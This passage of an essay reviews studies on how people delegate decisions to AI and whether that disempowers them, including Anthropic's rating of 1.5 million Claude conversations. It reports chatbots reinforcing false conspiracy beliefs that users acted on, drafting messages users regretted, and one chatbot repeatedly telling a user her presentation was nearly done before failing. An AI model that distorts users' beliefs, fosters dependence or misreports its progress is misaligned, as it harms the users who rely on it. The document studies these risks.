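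For new tasks, participants also said which adviser they would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them. They could refuse all three advisers, and did so 12% of the time for consulting and 38% of the time for acting. They chose an adviser to act for them in the other 62% of cases, but sharing a participant's values was evidently not always enough to get that permission.

These refusals don't establish a premium for control. The tasks were hypothetical, participants gave up nothing by refusing, and Park and colleagues didn't lead them to believe that an adviser would act as well as they would themselves. Someone who refused may have valued making the decision herself or feared that the program would send her boss an embarrassing message. Ferreira and colleagues measured a price for control over a machine, but their machine set its effort at random.

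A closer test of Ana's case would combine the two. Participants would first watch a capable AI system make the same decisions as they did, or better ones, and would then earn more if they let it decide. If they still paid to keep control, and the lotteries ruled out doubts about the result, mistrust would not explain their choice.

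## Evidence from AI use, interviews and surveys

Most of the laboratory experiments dealt with minor decisions. Outside the laboratory, people who use AI systems every day consult them about their health, jobs and relationships. Researchers can study records of these conversations to see which decisions people hand over, and use interviews and surveys to find out what they think about doing so.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

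*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. One version of Claude set aside irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read these conversations themselves.

They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might leave her with the right facts but pressure her, without her noticing, to rank economic needs above the environment. Or she might know the facts and care about the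 forest, but have so little time that she submits a public comment written by the chatbot that misstates her position.

On this definition, deferring to someone is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, value judgments that are not one's own, or actions that do not fit one's values. Sharma and colleagues point out that children rightly follow their parents' guidance, and that adults sometimes choose to accept another person's authority. Losing a skill is not disempowering by itself either. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still sees her situation accurately and acts on her own values. So if Ana's agent picks the savings plan that her values favour, she is not disempowered.

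Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, a rating of how far a conversation risks distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare this to a patient's visit to a doctor, who controls her prescriptions and much of what she knows about her illness. That control creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in her interests.

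The rating scale measures deference more than the definition suggests. For actions, a conversation counts as severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life. A long conversation in which Ana discussed her savings, her doctor and her messages with the agent might well get the worst rating, even if every decision suited her perfectly. The ratings for actions and value judgments therefore measure how often people let a chatbot take over more than how often this goes wrong.

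Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the research.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was severe in any of these respects. In about one in a hundred, the user regularly left significant decisions to Claude, but users very rarely handed over decisions across their whole lives.

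The rates varied widely by topic. Software development was the most common topic, and fewer than 1% of those conversations had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%). Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

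Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used one of its own models to rate the conversations. Two of the four researchers work for the company, which has an interest in finding few problems. The other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which warned that whole societies could lose influence to AI, so they might have been inclined to find more. *Who's in Charge?* later appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and other companies can use the published prompts to rate their own chatbots. But outsiders cannot check the original ratings, because the conversations are private.

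Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level of each other. But the scale has only four levels, and mild and moderate are one level apart, so ratings that close can still confuse the two. If the model had wrongly rated a tenth of the mild cases for beliefs as moderate, these mistakes would make up more than two-fifths of the cases it called moderate. The researchers say that their figures give a broad picture and are not precise estimates.

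### Liked at the time, regretted later

People who use Claude can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which sends the text to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues rated over 500,000 of these conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, for disempowerment potential. Those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the sample as a whole. This was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions, and was similar across topics.

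The users who approved may have been right. Someone who dreads phoning her landlord has reason to be pleased when Claude writes her a good script. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. People who rate conversations are also unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more hesitant answer.

Approval was well below average in conversations with signs that the user had acted against her values or adopted a value judgment that was not her own. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, typically saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. They had accepted the wording when they sent it, but it no longer seemed to be theirs. Some philosophers think that autonomy depends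 on not feeling alienated from one's values, and they would recognize this reaction as alienation.

The researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected and don't show that people who act on a chatbot's advice usually regret it. The cases would not include someone who sent a message Claude drafted, made peace with her brother and never mentioned it again, or someone who regretted the message but told a friend instead of Claude. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actions that people's values did not support in only about one conversation in 5,600, and they consider this a lower bound.

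The exception was users who seemed to have taken on a false belief from Claude and acted on it, who gave better ratings than average. Some came to think that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them. They ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and most showed no regret. They would be unlikely to still approve after informed reflection, because they would have learned that the belief was false. These cases are good evidence that people can be satisfied with something they would not endorse. But they involve a machine that gets things badly wrong, so they are weaker evidence about Ana, whose agent decides well.

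Anthropic stresses that users sought Claude's judgment themselves and were not passively manipulated. They asked what to do, or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. In the most dependent conversations, people asked for instructions before doing almost anything, even whether to shower or eat first. Wearers of the whispering earring were just as obedient, but its advice was always sound, while Claude was often guessing.

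If people like such answers, training could make chatbots give more of them. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a chatbot to take over, generated 32 answers to each, and let one of Anthropic's preference models choose among them. The answers it chose were about as likely to be disempowering as the others, so this model did little to encourage or discourage taking over.

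Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or different people may be giving feedback. Users also have fewer simple mistakes to report as chatbots improve, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the feedback.

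### What daily users say they gain

People who consult chatbots constantly often say this gives them control of their lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore during 2025. Most used chatbots daily, and some were friends or relatives of those users. The main participants recorded short video diaries, and the researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Google paid for the study and employs several of the researchers.

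Participants most often described feeling more able to shape their own lives. They said chatbots helped them finish tasks, think clearly, manage their emotions, deal with other people and, less often, find their way through institutions. Charmaine, in Singapore, believed her better emails had won her higher pay and more respect from male colleagues. Koh, whose son is autistic, no longer felt out of control and could now judge whether clinicians were worth listening to.

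If these accounts are accurate, Charmaine and Koh have gained agency. Koh still judges the clinicians and uses the chatbot to judge them better. Mill feared that people who let others choose for them would stop exercising their judgment, but people can also use a machine to exercise it on questions that were once too hard for them.

Participants kept using chatbots that had failed them. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked one for a presentation to show investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She intended to keep using it because she also credited it with helping her recognize spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people like Rhonda weigh the harm from a chatbot's mistakes against how capable it makes them feel, rather than first deciding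 whether it is trustworthy. People may therefore let machines decide a great deal long before any machine is as good as Ana's agent.

The study recorded how capable people felt, and Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or short-lived. They also chose main participants who had already built AI into their lives, so someone who had tried a chatbot for a month, felt less capable and given it up would not have qualified.

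Even these enthusiasts had doubts. Travis, an American who used AI to analyse data, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Lila believed that whatever ChatGPT wrote was much better than anything she could write, and wasted hours having it revise her work emails. But most of those who worried did not plan to change how they used AI.

Hardly anyone felt more able to influence the job market, the government or AI itself. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Berlin, described a "feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. A person can have more control over her own affairs and still feel she has none over the system around her. Ana might feel the same way if she lived in the town, where her agent would do whatever she asked but she could not dismiss the operator.

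### What people would hand over

Interviews with 51 people cannot show how common these attitudes are. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person considered one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. This is fairly close to offering them Ana's agent, though a system that can do a whole task may still do it badly.

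| Area | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Medicine and physical health | Not stated | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Most answers fell between these extremes. Money divided people more than most subjects did, since both refusing AI altogether and handing everything over to it were more popular than average. Ana's decision to let her agent manage her savings would seem sensible to some of these people and unacceptable to others.

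Of the attitudes Wheeler and colleagues examined, trust in the AI was by far the most strongly linked to wanting more automation. People who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted about 0.47 points more automation. Those who were one point more worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted about 0.08 points less.

These figures give some support to people who think nothing is lost when a perfect machine decides. If reluctance is mostly mistrust, a machine that deserved complete trust would remove most of it. But among people with equal trust, those who worried more about fulfilment were still more reluctant, so some people would probably want to keep certain tasks even if the machine were perfect. The survey shows only which attitudes occur together, not which causes which. For example, someone who is desperate to stop doing her accounts may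 persuade herself that the software is trustworthy.

The survey also asked what people would pay for an automated version of each task. The median was $5 a month, and about 30% of answers were zero. In the laboratory, by contrast, people gave up real winnings to avoid handing over a decision, but the survey's payments were hypothetical. People may also be willing to pay both to get rid of a chore and to keep a decision they care about.

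Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep control of the important decisions. One participant, for example, wanted an AI system to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. But the written answers as a whole support this conclusion only weakly. About 66% asked for help or suggestions, and 48% asked the AI to do the task or produce the result itself, with some answers asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override what the AI did, though some people may have taken that right for granted. People who wanted no AI did not see this question.

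Other surveys that Wheeler and colleagues cite also suggest that people want to stay involved. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) studied 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

This is what we would expect if people value deciding even when it doesn't improve the result. But a bookkeeper who wants to stay involved may want to keep her job. She may also know about problems in her company's accounts that an outside expert would miss, in which case her involvement does improve the result.

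In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, half of adults said that AI in everyday life worried them more than it excited them, and most wished they could better control its effects on them. They may have wanted an override like Ana's, or a say over the companies and public bodies that use AI on them. A better settings menu would give people the override, but to have a say, the town's residents would need some power over the operator.

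### When institutions decide

Wheeler and colleagues asked about tasks that people would otherwise do or arrange for themselves. A town's school places are more like bank loans, because somebody else hands them out. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to imagine an AI system assessing their loan application, helping with their medical treatment or teaching them. Each person chose 11 times between two imaginary systems, each with four ethical features, such as privacy or fairness.

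Freedom and autonomy ranked ninth out of eleven features, and privacy, fairness and transparency took the top three places. The differences were modest. The results imply that about 56% of people would choose a system that offers privacy over an otherwise identical one that offers solidarity, the least popular feature. About 51% would choose a system that offers freedom and autonomy over the one that offers solidarity.

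This doesn't necessarily show that most of us care little about freedom, though someone who thinks satisfied people have nothing to complain about could read it that way. Loan applicants have never approved their own loans, so they may not have seen what autonomy would add. When the AI system assessed loans, fairness became the most popular feature. Parents might likewise care more about whether the town's rule is fair than about choosing a school themselves. Support for transparency also suggests that people want to know how an institution reaches its decisions, which they would need to know to endorse them.

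Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Wheeler and colleagues asked whether AI should make political decisions. A person might let software assess her loan application but object to software that set her taxes, because she can try another bank if she is refused. Their results don't show whether people would accept the town's system, let alone a machine that wrote the laws.

Experts on AI seem more worried about who holds power than about individual users' dependence. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the following five years. The experts answered in three rounds and saw one another's reasoning. Concentration of power ranked second, with 23.5% of the experts naming it among the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth.

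When risks were ranked by expected severity, the concentration of power came fourth, while overreliance fell to 20th. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, which may explain part of the drop. The severity scale may explain more of it, because its examples of a catastrophe were over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilization-wide damage to democracy or privacy. It would be hard to use that scale to rate a country where people were prosperous and healthy but no longer made their own decisions.

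The experts also thought that users and the general public were the most exposed to these risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. One expert wrote that the people affected lack the "systemic leverage" to reduce the risks, much as Elsa had felt in Berlin.

### The people nobody has studied

Ratings, interviews and surveys measure different things, but all suggest that most people rely a good deal on their own judgment in personal matters and that a minority do not. Most conversations with Claude about relationships had little or no disempowerment potential, and few people in Wheeler's survey would leave their emotional support entirely to AI.

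People in distress or with unstable lives also appear to be the heaviest users of AI. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was more common when users were in distress or depended on Claude to get through the day. Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives used chatbots for the widest range of problems and reported the largest gains.

Angela, an American in the interview study, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her personal trainer, nutritionist, adviser and big sister. She credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired.

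The model that rated Claude's conversations might have flagged Angela's if it had read them, because one pattern it identified was a chatbot labelling partners as toxic or abusive and telling users to leave. Angela, however, thinks the chatbot transformed her life for the better. Both assessments could be right, since she may be much happier without her partner and still have let a machine judge him for her. Neither the rating method nor the interviews included his side, so they can't show whether the chatbot judged him fairly.

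None of these studies covers a population that is satisfied with everything. The chatbots made mistakes, and the people surveyed had to imagine machines that could do a whole task. Sharma and colleagues identify actual disempowerment mainly through regret or false beliefs. If Ana's agent decided well and she was happy with it, their method would not detect any loss, even if there was one. The town's residents would not appear in the records, because they never talk to the system that allocates their school places.

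Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them from one conversation to the next. Researchers could go further and follow people like Ana for years, show them a log of how their agent had influenced them, and ask whether they still approved of that influence. That would test endorsement as well as satisfaction. But people who minded losing control would probably be the first to stop using their agents, so the users who remained after ten years might be content partly because those people had left.
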